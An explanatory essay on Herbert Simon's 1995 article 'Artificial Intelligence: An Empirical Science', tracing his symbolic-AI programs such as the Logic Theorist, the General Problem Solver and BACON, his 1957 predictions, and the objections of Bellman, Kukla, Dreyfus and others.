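# Herbert Simon's 1995 Article "Artificial Intelligence: An Empirical Science"

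## What had Simon built and predicted before 1995?

"Artificial Intelligence: An Empirical Science" is an article by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1995. Simon argued that AI is an empirical science in which people make progress by building programs and studying what they do. By then he had been doing this for forty years. He had also publicly forecast where the work would lead, sometimes with deadlines, and his critics remembered those forecasts.

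Simon (1916–2001) started out as a political scientist. At nineteen he studied how the Milwaukee city government made budget choices, such as whether to plant trees or hire a recreation director. He continued to study how people make decisions through his work in economics, psychology and computing. His best-known idea is bounded rationality, which holds that people have too much information and too little capacity to process it, so they settle for the first option that is good enough. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. His closest collaborator was Allen Newell (1927–1992), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, and later at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Simon taught. Newell described his central concern as "the quest for understanding the nature of the mind" (quoted in Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992). The two men shared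 the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

Simon was drawn to computers at RAND in the early 1950s, when he saw Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw use one to lay pictures of aircraft over a map. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni* (Stewart, 1994), he recalled that the machine was manipulating symbols as well as numbers, and that this "sounded a lot like thinking".

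### Searching with rules of thumb

Chess shows the difficulty that any such thinking machine has to overcome. In the interview, Simon counted about 20 possible moves, 20 replies to each, and 20 further moves after each reply, which makes about 8,000 positions. No person can examine them all, and after a few more moves there are too many for a computer as well. Simon and Newell addressed this with heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to pick out promising options and tries only those. Heuristic search can miss the solution, but it can finish in a reasonable time.

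In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace heuristic search to Simon's work on bounded rationality and to Newell's studies with the mathematician George Pólya, who worked on rules of thumb for solving mathematical problems. Simon told them in a letter that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of AI, had independently thought of modelling symbolic processes on a computer but "had no glimpse of heuristic search" as the way to organise the programs. This is one participant's account, but it shows what Simon regarded as his own contribution. Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Minsky all worked in what people now call symbolic AI, the approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them.

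### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon first put heuristic search to work in the Logic Theorist, a program for finding proofs in elementary logic. They took their theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. (It happened to be on Simon's shelf.)

The program worked backwards from the statement to be proved. It first tried substitution, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing variables with other expressions. If this failed, it looked for a theorem that would reduce the target to an easier problem. To prove *q* by detachment, it looked for a theorem of the form "*p* implies *q*" and then tried to prove *p*. To prove "*p* implies *r*" by chaining, it looked for a theorem of the form "*p* implies *q*" and then tried to prove "*q* implies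 *r*".

For example, substitution in the axioms does not produce the statement "*p* implies *p*". But an earlier theorem in the book is "*p* implies (*p* or *p*)", so by chaining it is enough to prove "(*p* or *p*) implies *p*". That is an axiom, so the search ends after one step. On harder theorems, each subproblem can lead to others, and a good search follows only some of them.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, reported three experiments on JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer. In the first, they presented the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia* in order, and the program proved 38. About half the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. In the second, they erased the theorems it had proved and asked it to prove a later one, 2.12, again. The program failed, though it had needed only about ten seconds the first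 time. In the third, they put back one earlier theorem as a hint, and the program proved 2.12 in fifteen minutes.

Newell, Shaw and Simon took this sensitivity to order and hints as a sign that the program resembled a human solver, since people show it too. They also estimated that an exhaustive search would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The comparison is a little generous to them, because they had devised the exhaustive alternative themselves, but it does establish that the program succeeded because it searched selectively, not because the machine was fast. Their claim that the program resembled human thought is less secure. They knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes, and answered that nobody else had yet specified any mechanism that could do the task at all.

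Simon announced the program before it ran on a computer. In January 1956 he told a class that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". At that point, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students were carrying out the program's instructions by hand. The program produced its first proof on the JOHNNIAC computer that August.

Nobody seems to have run the 1956 version on a computer until Moews and Shrager published a reconstruction in *Executable Archaeology* (November 2026). Moews transcribed the printed code, wrote an interpreter for its language and ran the program on the same 52 theorems. It proved 40, compared with the 38 that Newell, Shaw and Simon had reported for the later JOHNNIAC version, so the famous figure looks sound. In May 1956, Newell and Simon had forecast from hand simulation that the program would prove the theorems of the chapter, and that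 forecast looks very nearly right.

The figure of 40 comes from a repaired program. The printed code could loop forever because it would replace a variable with an expression containing that variable. Moews had to fix this and rewrite parts of the chaining method. In the rerun, the program could use every earlier theorem, including those it had failed to prove, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon mention storing only the proved ones in their 1958 account. The 1956 program could report that a proof existed but could not print it. Moews and Shrager read this as a sign that Newell and Simon put formalising the search ahead of producing a readable proof at the time.

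### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon next asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems. The researchers noticed that people compare where they are with where they want to be, pick out a difference and look for something that reduces it. This method, called means-ends analysis, became the core of the General Problem Solver, which followed the Logic Theorist within a year or two and was not limited to logic.

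Simon explained it to Stewart with a trip to the airport. The present state and the goal differ in location, by about 20 miles. The program searches its memory for tools that reduce differences of that kind and finds a bicycle, a helicopter and a taxi. If it picks the taxi, it must first get hold of one. This is a new difference, which the telephone can remove. Once the program reaches a tool it can apply immediately, it works forward again. The call brings the taxi, and the taxi covers the 20 miles. The program never tries walking, because the information about walking in its memory rules that out.

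The procedure is general, but someone must first put knowledge specific to the problem into memory, such as the taxis, the telephones and their conditions, and describe the situation in terms of places and distances. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon conceded that the question of how a system constructs a suitable description of a new problem was "still very much on the frontier" of research.

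The lecture also gave the general theory behind the programs. A physical symbol system is a device that stores symbols, which are physical patterns, and arranges them into larger structures that it can create, modify, copy and destroy. Unlike a device that only rearranges patterns, it is also capable of designation and interpretation. A structure designates an object if the system can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. Interpretation means that a structure can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. By this definition, an ordinary general-purpose computer comes very close to being a physical symbol system.

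Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything that shows general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They also hypothesised that these systems solve problems by heuristic search.

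### The four predictions of November 1957

By the time of the lecture, Simon had a reputation as a forecaster, mostly because of one after-dinner speech. He gave it on 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of that speech, whose content was the two men's joint work. Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions in business and government, and Simon wanted to tell its practitioners what their field was missing.

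Simon divided problems into well-structured and ill-structured ones. People can state a well-structured problem explicitly and in numbers, and solve it by known methods that are feasible to carry out. He described three ways a problem can be ill-structured. Its essential variables may be words rather than quantities, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague and hard to measure, like the quality of an educational system. Or there may be no workable procedure for solving it, which he thought was true of most practical problems. Operations research had so far helped the factory manager more than the vice-president, because nearly all top-level decisions were ill-structured and still rested on judgement and intuition.

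Simon then announced that the barrier was coming down. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces his evidence at length. He had the Logic Theorist, a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a program that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several with the rudiments of chess. At the University of Illinois the ILLIAC computer was composing music, which a judge whom Simon trusted had found aesthetically interesting. He warned his audience that successful examples of heuristic problem solving were still "very few". On the basis of these developments and the speed of the research, he predicted that within ten years:

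1. a digital computer would hold the world chess championship, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or else "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

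The chess prediction makes an exception only if the rules bar the computer from competing, so it still fails if the machine plays too weakly. The second prediction requires the computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it. Some copies of the fourth, including the one on Conversable Economist, stop at "qualitative statements". This makes the prediction nearly empty, since a psychologist could meet it by putting a theory into ordinary words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein print the full version, which makes the strong claim that the computer program would become the standard language of psychology.

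Simon's examples were relevant to two of his three kinds of ill-structured problem. Proofs in logic are symbolic rather than numerical, and the Logic Theorist found proofs even though an exhaustive search was not feasible. The third kind of problem has a vague goal, and the only example of it was the ILLIAC's music. Logic and chess have clear goals, because there are rules for what counts as a valid proof or a win. Vague goals were a large part of what made the vice-president's decisions hard. Simon also argued from the speed of research, but he had only about two years of work to go on.

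Simon went further, telling the audience that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted, without giving a date, that in "a visible future" they would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

### Bellman's reply and the claim of 1965

Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who invented dynamic programming, a technique for problems that call for a sequence of decisions, answered in the same journal. His 1958 letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, jokingly offered a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wished to be a prophet with honour in his own time: "Never make negative predictions." Bellman thought it "irresponsible", as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him, to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean when applied to machines.

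Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summarized the charges as being that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered them one by one. It also defended their vocabulary, saying they had used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". Bellman's complaint is a reasonable objection to the talk of thinking machines, and perhaps to the prediction about music, but it doesn't apply to the prediction about chess, which anyone could check without defining thought.

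Simon's most sweeping dated forecast was that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Accounts differ on when he made it: The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) gives 1956, while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AI forecasts, attributes it to his 1965 book *The shape of automation for men and management*. The second attribution is more specific and would put the deadline at 1985 instead of 1976. Both sources are second-hand, so the date and exact wording are less certain than those of the four predictions.

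The first deadline to arrive was that of the banquet speech, and November 1967 passed with the chess prediction unmet.

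## Why did Simon call AI an empirical science?

Two months before that deadline, Simon was defending his field on other grounds. He, Newell and Alan Perlis, a colleague at Carnegie, wrote a letter to the journal *Science*, titled *Computer Science*, to answer people who doubted that there could be a science of computers (Newell, Perlis and Simon, 1967). They argued that wherever there are phenomena, there can be a science to describe and explain them, so there is a computer science for computers just as there is botany for plants.

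Simon was still making this argument 28 years later, by then about AI in particular. Simon (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out to define AI, show that it is a science, and use its history to propose priorities for the field. This account relies on the article's abstract and on other places where Simon made the same case, chiefly the 1975 Turing lecture, a 1993 conference talk and the 1994 *Omni* interview.

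Simon argued that a running computer program is a real object, and usually too complicated for anyone to predict how it will behave. Researchers therefore have to build it and observe what it does. Once they have built many programs, they can look for what the successful ones have in common, and these findings make up most of the field's theory.

### Building a program to find out what it does

Simon thought researchers could make discoveries about computer programs even though people design them, unlike the plants that botanists study. Some people had concluded that there was nothing to discover, because they thought a computer system was whatever its makers decided. Simon told Stewart that such systems are "whatever you can make them". Designers can choose what to attempt but not whether it works. Simon's example was parallel processing, in which many processors share a task. Researchers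 had learned which kinds of parallelism are possible mostly by running experiments on parallel machines.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) described the development of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. The designers had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most of the early designs had serious faults, and most forecasts of their performance were badly wrong. The designers made progress by building the systems, observing how they behaved and changing them. Simon conceded that theory might have made this trial and error unnecessary, but he knew nobody familiar with such systems who could say how. A footnote to this discussion refers readers to the 1995 article.

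Computer systems are hard to predict partly because their behaviour depends on things outside the machine. The behaviour of a time-sharing system depends on what its users ask of it, and the success of a chess program or a theorem prover depends on the problems it is given. Simon thought that researchers knew too little about those problems to predict how selectively a program could search.

In the Turing lecture, Newell and Simon called each new program an experiment that "poses a question to nature". They compared computer science with astronomy, economics and geology, where much of the evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. But they thought computer scientists had an advantage because they can inspect a program and relate its structure to its behaviour. If a theorem prover gets stuck because the number of possibilities grows too quickly, a few runs and a look at the program will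 reveal the flaw, without the need to build a hundred copies and do statistics on them.

This is a loose use of the word "experiment". If someone builds a program and it works, they learn that the design is good enough for the task, but not which part of the design made it work. Some of the tests on the Logic Theorist were closer to experiments in the ordinary sense. When Newell, Shaw and Simon erased its stored theorems and ran it again, they changed one thing and compared the results.

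### Laws without equations

In an invited talk at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Simon (1993) complained of a "rather steady drift" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* from describing and evaluating particular programs toward proving theorems about intelligence. He said that the vast bulk of what people understood about machine intelligence came from 35 years of building programs and examining their performance. Researchers had then developed theory by identifying components and processes that many of the programs shared. Simon wrote that there were "no 'Three Laws of Motion' of AI." Some of the theory was mathematical, but most of it took the form of what he called laws of qualitative structure.

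A law of qualitative structure is a broad, non-mathematical generalisation that organises a science. Newell and Simon gave several examples in their lecture. According to the cell doctrine in biology, cells are the building blocks of all living things. The doctrine originally left out what is inside a cell, which biologists worked out later. In plate tectonics, the earth's surface consists of a few dozen moving plates, which explains the shapes of the continents and where earthquakes happen. According to the germ theory, microscopic organisms cause most diseases. The theory has many exceptions, but it is still valuable because it helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for.

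Atomism also began as a qualitative idea, that each element consists of small, uniform particles. But atoms are so simple, and come in so few kinds, that scientists soon turned the idea into a quantitative theory. Cells, tectonic plates and germs are too varied for that. In 1993 Simon placed AI with molecular biology and geophysics, so he evidently expected it to stay mostly qualitative.

Newell and Simon's candidate for such a law was the physical symbol system hypothesis. They said that it could be false and that only evidence about the natural world could show whether it was. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon wrote that programs that act intelligently support the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence, while experiments suggesting that the human brain operates as a symbol system support the claim that they are necessary.

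It is much easier to imagine refuting the claim of necessity than the claim of sufficiency. One clearly intelligent system that did not work by manipulating symbols would refute necessity. But the claim of sufficiency is only that people *can* organise a large enough symbol system to show general intelligence, so whenever a program fails, its defenders can reply that somebody will organise the next one better. A successful program would confirm sufficiency, but it is hard to say what failure would refute it.

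### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon's work on scientific discovery shows the method in use. From the late 1970s he worked with Pat Langley and others on BACON, a series of programs that look for laws in tables of numbers. They named the series after Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English philosopher who urged scientists to reason from observations. They wanted to know whether a few rules of thumb were enough to find laws that had made scientists famous.

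One of these laws was Kepler's third law. In 1618, Johannes Kepler found that the square of the time a planet takes to go around the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. To find this relation, BACON needs two rules. It computes the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and their product if one rises as the other falls. It stops when it reaches a quantity that is nearly constant.

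The table shows these steps for three planets. *D* is the distance from the sun, with the earth's distance as 1, and *P* is the period in years. The figures are rounded modern values, like those Wolfram (2019) lists for the whole solar system in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law*.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
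| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides one by the other. The ratio *D*/*P* is not constant but falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. This is not constant either but rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies it by *D*/*P* and gets *D*³/*P*². The result is very close to 1 for all three planets, so the program has found Kepler's third law.

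When Stewart called this a lucky guess, Simon replied that it "wasn't luck at all", because BACON searched very selectively. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and showed that, with the tightest limit on complexity that still allows Kepler's law, their version can form only ten expressions. Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported that a later version had also found forms of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law, the ideal gas law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration.

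Simon also told Stewart that he and his colleagues had given BACON "the same data" as Kepler had. This is too generous. The first version worked on three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes an admission from the 1987 book by Langley, Simon and two colleagues that they had contrived these figures "to fit Kepler's law exactly". BACON.3 had realistic distances for six planets, almost the same as Kepler's. In place of the periods it had angles, from which it worked out the speed *s* at which each planet circles the sun, in degrees per day. It found that *D*³*s*² is about 0.971 for all six. (Heeffer prints the expression without the square, but the figures fit only with it.)

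Heeffer objects that Kepler's book contains no such table of angles. This seems a minor point, since Kepler knew the periods, and anyone who knows a planet's period can work out its average speed in degrees. Heeffer's other objection is more interesting. The three imaginary planets fit many formulas besides Kepler's, including this one:

*P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 3/5

The first BACON could not have found this formula, because its rules lead to products and ratios. Heeffer concludes that the programmers set up the rules to find Kepler's law. His example is weaker than it looks, because a formula of this type can pass through any three points with different distances, and a fourth planet would show that it is wrong. At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the rival formula gives 69. But Heeffer is right that people decided which kinds of formula the program could consider,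 and that this choice contributed a lot to the result.

How much this matters depends on what BACON is supposed to explain. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) wrote in *The Search for Regularity* that their goal was to develop methods "sufficient for making such discoveries", not to explain historical details. BACON does provide such a method for the step from a table to a formula. But Simon sometimes claimed more, as when he told Stewart that BACON's successes gave an increasingly convincing explanation of how people had originally made these discoveries.

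Kepler himself seems to have taken a different route. He believed that God had planned the universe on geometrical principles, and he tried to match proportions from geometry and music to the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. He had worked on those observations for seventeen years when the idea for the third law came to him on 8 March 1618. He rejected it after a calculation but returned to it on 15 May. Heeffer says induction from data "not at all fits" this discovery. He also concedes that nobody knows exactly how Kepler got the idea, so his conclusion is stronger than his evidence.

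There is better evidence that people *can* work as BACON does. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people figures equivalent to Kepler's without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. However, Qin and Simon had already chosen which two of a planet's many measurable quantities to compare.

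Simon acknowledged this limit in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), where he wrote that people need suitable data before they can find a formula to fit, and compared this to the recipe for rabbit stew: "first catch the rabbit". He thought heuristic search was also behind other things scientists do, such as formulating problems, designing experiments and inventing instruments. His group wrote separate programs for some other parts of scientific work. One of them, GLAUBER, looks for patterns in facts about chemical reactions and can arrive at the rule that acids react with alkalis to form salts. Langley and his co-authors called this rule a law of qualitative structure, the same kind of law that Simon expected the science of AI to find.

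### Engineering, mathematics or science?

Many of Simon's colleagues did not think of AI as a science. Nils Nilsson, who wrote one of its early textbooks, argued in 1971 that AI was, or soon would be, an engineering discipline, because its main goal is to build things. On this view, a program succeeds if it does something useful, whether or not anyone can explain why it works.

Simon agreed that people build programs to use them, but he and Newell said in the Turing lecture that researchers also build them to discover new phenomena. They said society often mistakenly assumes that every program is a product or a step towards one. The same program can serve both purposes, so its scientific value depends largely on whether anyone studies it once it works. Buchanan (1988), in *Artificial intelligence as an experimental science*, took Simon's side, seeing no compelling reason why the methods of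 the physical sciences should fail in AI. He meant his study partly to describe AI research and partly to advise researchers on making it more productive, which suggests that they did not yet use these methods consistently.

John McCarthy proposed another alternative to Simon's approach, which was to write down common-sense knowledge as statements in formal logic so that a machine could deduce what to do. Researchers in this tradition can make progress without running a program, by proving what follows from what. The great advantage of this method is that a theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, whereas experimenters learn about the programs they have run. A theorem can also show that something is impossible. Doyle (1996) listed mathematical foundations as an area of AI in its own right, which formalises the concepts and techniques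 of the other areas.

Newell and Simon had given this side a good example in their own lecture. They said that two of the deepest insights into computing came from the 1930s, before modern computers existed. One was that some things cannot be computed, and the other was that a single universal machine can do whatever any other machine can.

Simon objected mainly to where theorists got their assumptions. He told Stewart that they "dream up postulates", prove theorems from them and then hope that the results have something to do with the real world. He made the same complaint about economists, who he said were so impressed by the mathematics of physics that they built elaborate models on "any kind of crazy assumptions". He said that even physicists run experiments first. In his 1993 talk he warned that a "premature or excessive" concern with formal theory would stifle progress. That leaves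 room for mathematics once people have enough experience to know what to formalise, so he disagreed with the logicians largely about when to use it and how much.

The philosopher André Kukla made a more basic objection, that AI is not empirical at all. In *Is AI an empirical science?*, Kukla (1989) argued that AI researchers construct programs, and that the steps a program will carry out follow from its text by deduction. A careful enough reader could work them out without looking at a machine, just as a mathematician works out a proof. Pećnjak (2010) presented this argument to Croatian readers in *Umjetna inteligencija* in order to answer it.

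Newell and Simon had argued that AI is empirical because it tests a hypothesis that could have been false. Kukla replied that pure reasoning is sometimes enough to test such a hypothesis. His example was the statement "Fermat's mathematical intuitions were always correct". This claim about one man's mind could be false, but checking it would require proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which is pure mathematics.

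Pećnjak answers that the proof would not be enough, because someone would also have to find out what Fermat's intuitions were. He adds that programmers draw on psychologists' findings about how people solve problems, and that a field is empirical in a minimal sense if even part of it depends on experience. This standard is weak enough that a branch of mathematics that took its problems from physics might meet it.

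*Are AI and mechanics empirical disciplines?* (1999) gives a more direct answer. It says that one argument for Kukla's conclusion confuses physical computers with abstract models of them. Mathematicians can prove things about a model, but it takes experiments to find out whether a real machine behaves like the model.

That is correct, but it does not fully answer Kukla's point. Newell, Shaw and Simon ran the Logic Theorist to find out what the program would do, not to test whether RAND's hardware worked. Kukla could say that they were using the computer as a calculator, to carry out a deduction too long to do by hand. Simon's argument is stronger when the result depends on something outside the program. Nobody could deduce from the code of a time-sharing system what its users would ask of it. Nor could anyone deduce from BACON's code that people search for formulas in a similar way, or that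 many laws of physics are simple enough for its rules to find.

Researchers still learn about programs the way Simon described. Miller and Banerjee tested their new version of BACON against PySR, a modern program that also searches for formulas, on data with added random errors. One test used 27 data points that followed the ideal gas law, which relates the volume of a gas to its pressure, temperature and quantity. BACON's formula was about ten times as accurate on the true values, while PySR's fitted the errors more closely. PySR did better on larger and noisier datasets. Miller and Banerjee hypothesise that BACON did better on the small set because it takes averages, which cancel out some of the errors. Their main finding is a rough generalisation about which kind of program suits which kind of data.

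Experiments matter even more for deep neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. Programmers write the procedure that trains a network, but the finished network consists largely of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Miller and Banerjee point out that such a network lacks the explainability of BACON. The lack of explainability strengthens Simon's argument that people have to observe a system to find out how it behaves. It also removes much of the advantage that he and Newell claimed for computer science in 1975. Researchers can look at every number in a trained network, but they usually can't find a flaw by reading them, so they often need the many runs and the statistics that Newell and Simon had hoped to avoid.

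## How did Simon answer Dreyfus and Searle?

Kukla questioned what kind of subject AI is, while two other philosophers, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, raised doubts about its programs. Dreyfus doubted that symbolic AI could reproduce most of what people do every day. Searle argued that even if a program could hold any conversation a person could, running it would not produce any understanding. Simon could hope to answer Dreyfus with better programs, but no program would have counted as evidence against Searle's claim.

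### Dreyfus on rules and know-how

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that students from the AI laboratory attended his course on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. They told him that philosophers had spent 2,000 years in armchairs without understanding intelligence, and that the laboratory was succeeding. RAND then asked him to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), was hostile, and he followed it with the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

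He restated the argument in 1988 with his brother Stuart, a professor of engineering, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They argued that Newell and Simon had inherited an old philosophical assumption that understanding something means having a theory of it, with simple elements and rules for combining them. Leibniz applied this even to the unwritten skills of tradesmen, which he thought were "just another theory more complex and particular". The physical symbol system hypothesis turned the assumption into a claim researchers could test.

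Heidegger denied that everyday skill works this way. Someone using a hammer relies on skill and on familiarity with other tools, the purpose of the job and the people it is for. They don't need to have any of this in mind as a set of facts. The Dreyfus brothers called it know-how, or "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases". A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may simply learn what typical ones do and how to respond. When researchers tried to write out this knowledge as facts and rules, they either needed more common sense to understand the rules or ended up with formulas too complicated for a child to have in mind.

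The brothers thought the history of AI supported this view. Around 1970, researchers at MIT wrote programs for tiny artificial worlds, such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which obeyed commands in simple English about a world of blocks. They hoped to make such worlds more realistic and join them together. But people can make sense of business or the theatre only because they already share one everyday world, so the brothers saw no way to assemble that world from separate pieces. Minsky then proposed "frames", which store what one can normally expect of a situation such as a child's birthday party. Frames did not solve the problem either, and Winograd lost faith in AI and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students. The brothers concluded that AI had put the old assumption to "an empirical test, and it had failed".

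This argument uses Simon's view of AI as an empirical science against him. But it rests on a run of failures, and ten or fifteen years of trouble with common sense is weak evidence that symbolic programs can never have it.

Dreyfus also accused Simon of promising too much. He and his brother quote Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. They cite page 96 of his 1965 book for it, so 1965 is the more likely date of the forecast. In 1988, three years after that deadline, they wrote that AI had not even begun to fulfil the forecast.

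### Intuition as recognition

Simon agreed that experts rely on intuition, but he didn't think it was mysterious. He told Stewart that insight, intuition and recognition "are all synonymous". A person notices a familiar pattern, which brings up the knowledge stored with it. You recognise your mother in the street at once, but you can't say which features you recognised her by. So the fact that experts can't explain an intuition is no reason to think a program couldn't have it. In 1995, the same year as the article, Simon also gave a conference paper on intuition, *Explaining the Ineffable*.

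His main evidence came from chess. He and his colleague Bill Chase gave players five seconds to look at a position from a well-played game and then asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters put about 24 or 25 pieces back correctly, and weekend players six or seven. When Simon and Chase placed the same pieces at random, the weekend players again managed six or seven, and the grandmasters managed the same number or perhaps one more.

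The random boards rule out the explanation that grandmasters have better eyesight or better memories in general. Simon concluded that they see familiar groups of pieces. The experiment tests memory for positions, not the choice of moves. To make the link to good play, Simon pointed to exhibitions in which a grandmaster plays 50 weak players at once and wins 48 of the games. With only a few seconds at each board, the grandmaster has no time to look ahead. He plays ordinary moves until he notices a familiar mistake, such as a doubled pawn (two pawns of the same colour on one file).

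Stewart asked whether grandmasters take in the whole board at once, which is close to what Dreyfus believed. Simon cited a Russian psychologist who had tracked players' eye movements and found that grandmasters looked at all the important squares within five seconds and at almost none of the others. Simon and his colleagues got the same result from a simple program. It starts at the biggest piece near the centre, finds another piece that this one attacks or defends, shifts its attention there and repeats.

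In the 1960s, Simon and George Baylor also wrote MATER, a program that looks for mating combinations, sequences of moves that end in checkmate. It tested whether each move was powerful, followed up only those that were, and never looked at more than 100 choices. MATER found most of the celebrated combinations in chess books, in which brilliant players had looked about eight moves ahead. Stewart asked whether it had the same insight as a champion, "so to speak", and Simon replied that the qualifier was unnecessary.

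MATER is good evidence that a few rules can find moves that seem to require a flash of genius. But Simon chose a favourable part of the game. In a mating attack, the most powerful moves usually leave the opponent very few replies, so a program that follows only those moves has little to search. It is much harder to write a rule that picks out the good moves in a quiet position.

### Context outside chess

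By 1988 the Dreyfus brothers agreed with Simon that experts recognise patterns. They disagreed about whether a programmer can break those patterns down into elements that mean the same thing in every situation. Doing so is fairly easy in chess, because everything relevant is on the board. For example, a program can find a doubled pawn by checking the files.

Outside chess, it is often unclear what is relevant. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, calls this the frame problem, the difficulty of explaining without magic how a system can respond to what matters when what matters depends on context. The General Problem Solver could choose a taxi to the airport because somebody had stored the relevant facts. A traveller also knows that a taxi is a bad idea during a drivers' strike or when the road has flooded, and could list many more exceptions without having thought of any of them before.

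Simon did give an account of context, in *Literary Criticism* (1994). He wrote that people associate a vast amount of information with a word like "religion", but that only some of it comes to mind when they read the word. Which part does depends on the surrounding text and on what else has recently been active in memory. Context usually changes gradually. In Simon's example, the reader of a Camus passage set in a Dutch bar can therefore safely assume that the next sentence is still set there.

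This is plausible as psychology, but it treats context as more items in memory, and Dreyfus's point was that nobody could finish listing the items. The Dreyfus brothers cited Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's mentor, as a warning. Husserl believed that the background of everyday life was a very complex system of beliefs and that philosophers could make it explicit. He spent 25 years trying to do this for everyday objects and kept finding more that he had to include. At 75 he called the work an "infinite task". The chess experiments give no reason to think that programmers would finish it sooner.

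In a paper with Alonso Vera, Simon extended his claim to driving, saying that a "symbolic pattern recognition cum production system" could model the driver's part. (A production system is a set of if-then rules.) Clancey replied in *Situated Action* that nobody denied such models were possible. He objected that a model which generates the same behaviour is still only an abstraction, not the mechanism in the driver's head. He may be right, but this does little to support Dreyfus. If a programmer could write rules that coped with everything a driver meets on the road, Dreyfus would have been wrong about what rules can do, even if people drive by some other mechanism.

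### Papert's defence

Simon told Stewart that AI's disappointing record was "a myth that Mr. Dreyfus began promulgating back in the Seventies". Bellman, the mathematician who had objected to the banquet speech, once compared AI researchers to people who climb a tree to get to the moon and report great progress towards the top of the tree. Dreyfus had a similar worry. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he rejected the principle that moving from simple problems to complex ones just takes more of the same. Simon answered that the amount of published research showed steady progress over 35 years, and that physics too had great years with "mostly confusion in between". Counting publications doesn't answer Bellman, because researchers can publish a great deal without getting closer to their goal. The comparison with physics is a better answer, since it shows that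 a bad decade is weak evidence against a field.

Simon's fiercest defender was Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) called the charges against Simon "completely unfounded". He said that Dreyfus took the difficulties Newell and Simon had reported for particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. Papert seems right to reject the charge that Simon hid his difficulties, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves reported that the Logic Theorist had failed to prove theorem 2.12 a second time. But Papert also thought it would be easier to accuse Simon of underestimating AI in public, which is hard to accept given Simon's forecasts.

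Papert complained that Dreyfus wrote about computer chess as if nothing had happened since 1960, when a child beat a program that was not yet fully debugged. Simon remembered the child as ten years old and "a pretty bright one". While Dreyfus's paper was in press, a chess program at MIT beat Dreyfus himself. The loss was embarrassing for him, but a program could beat him and still be far from world-championship level.

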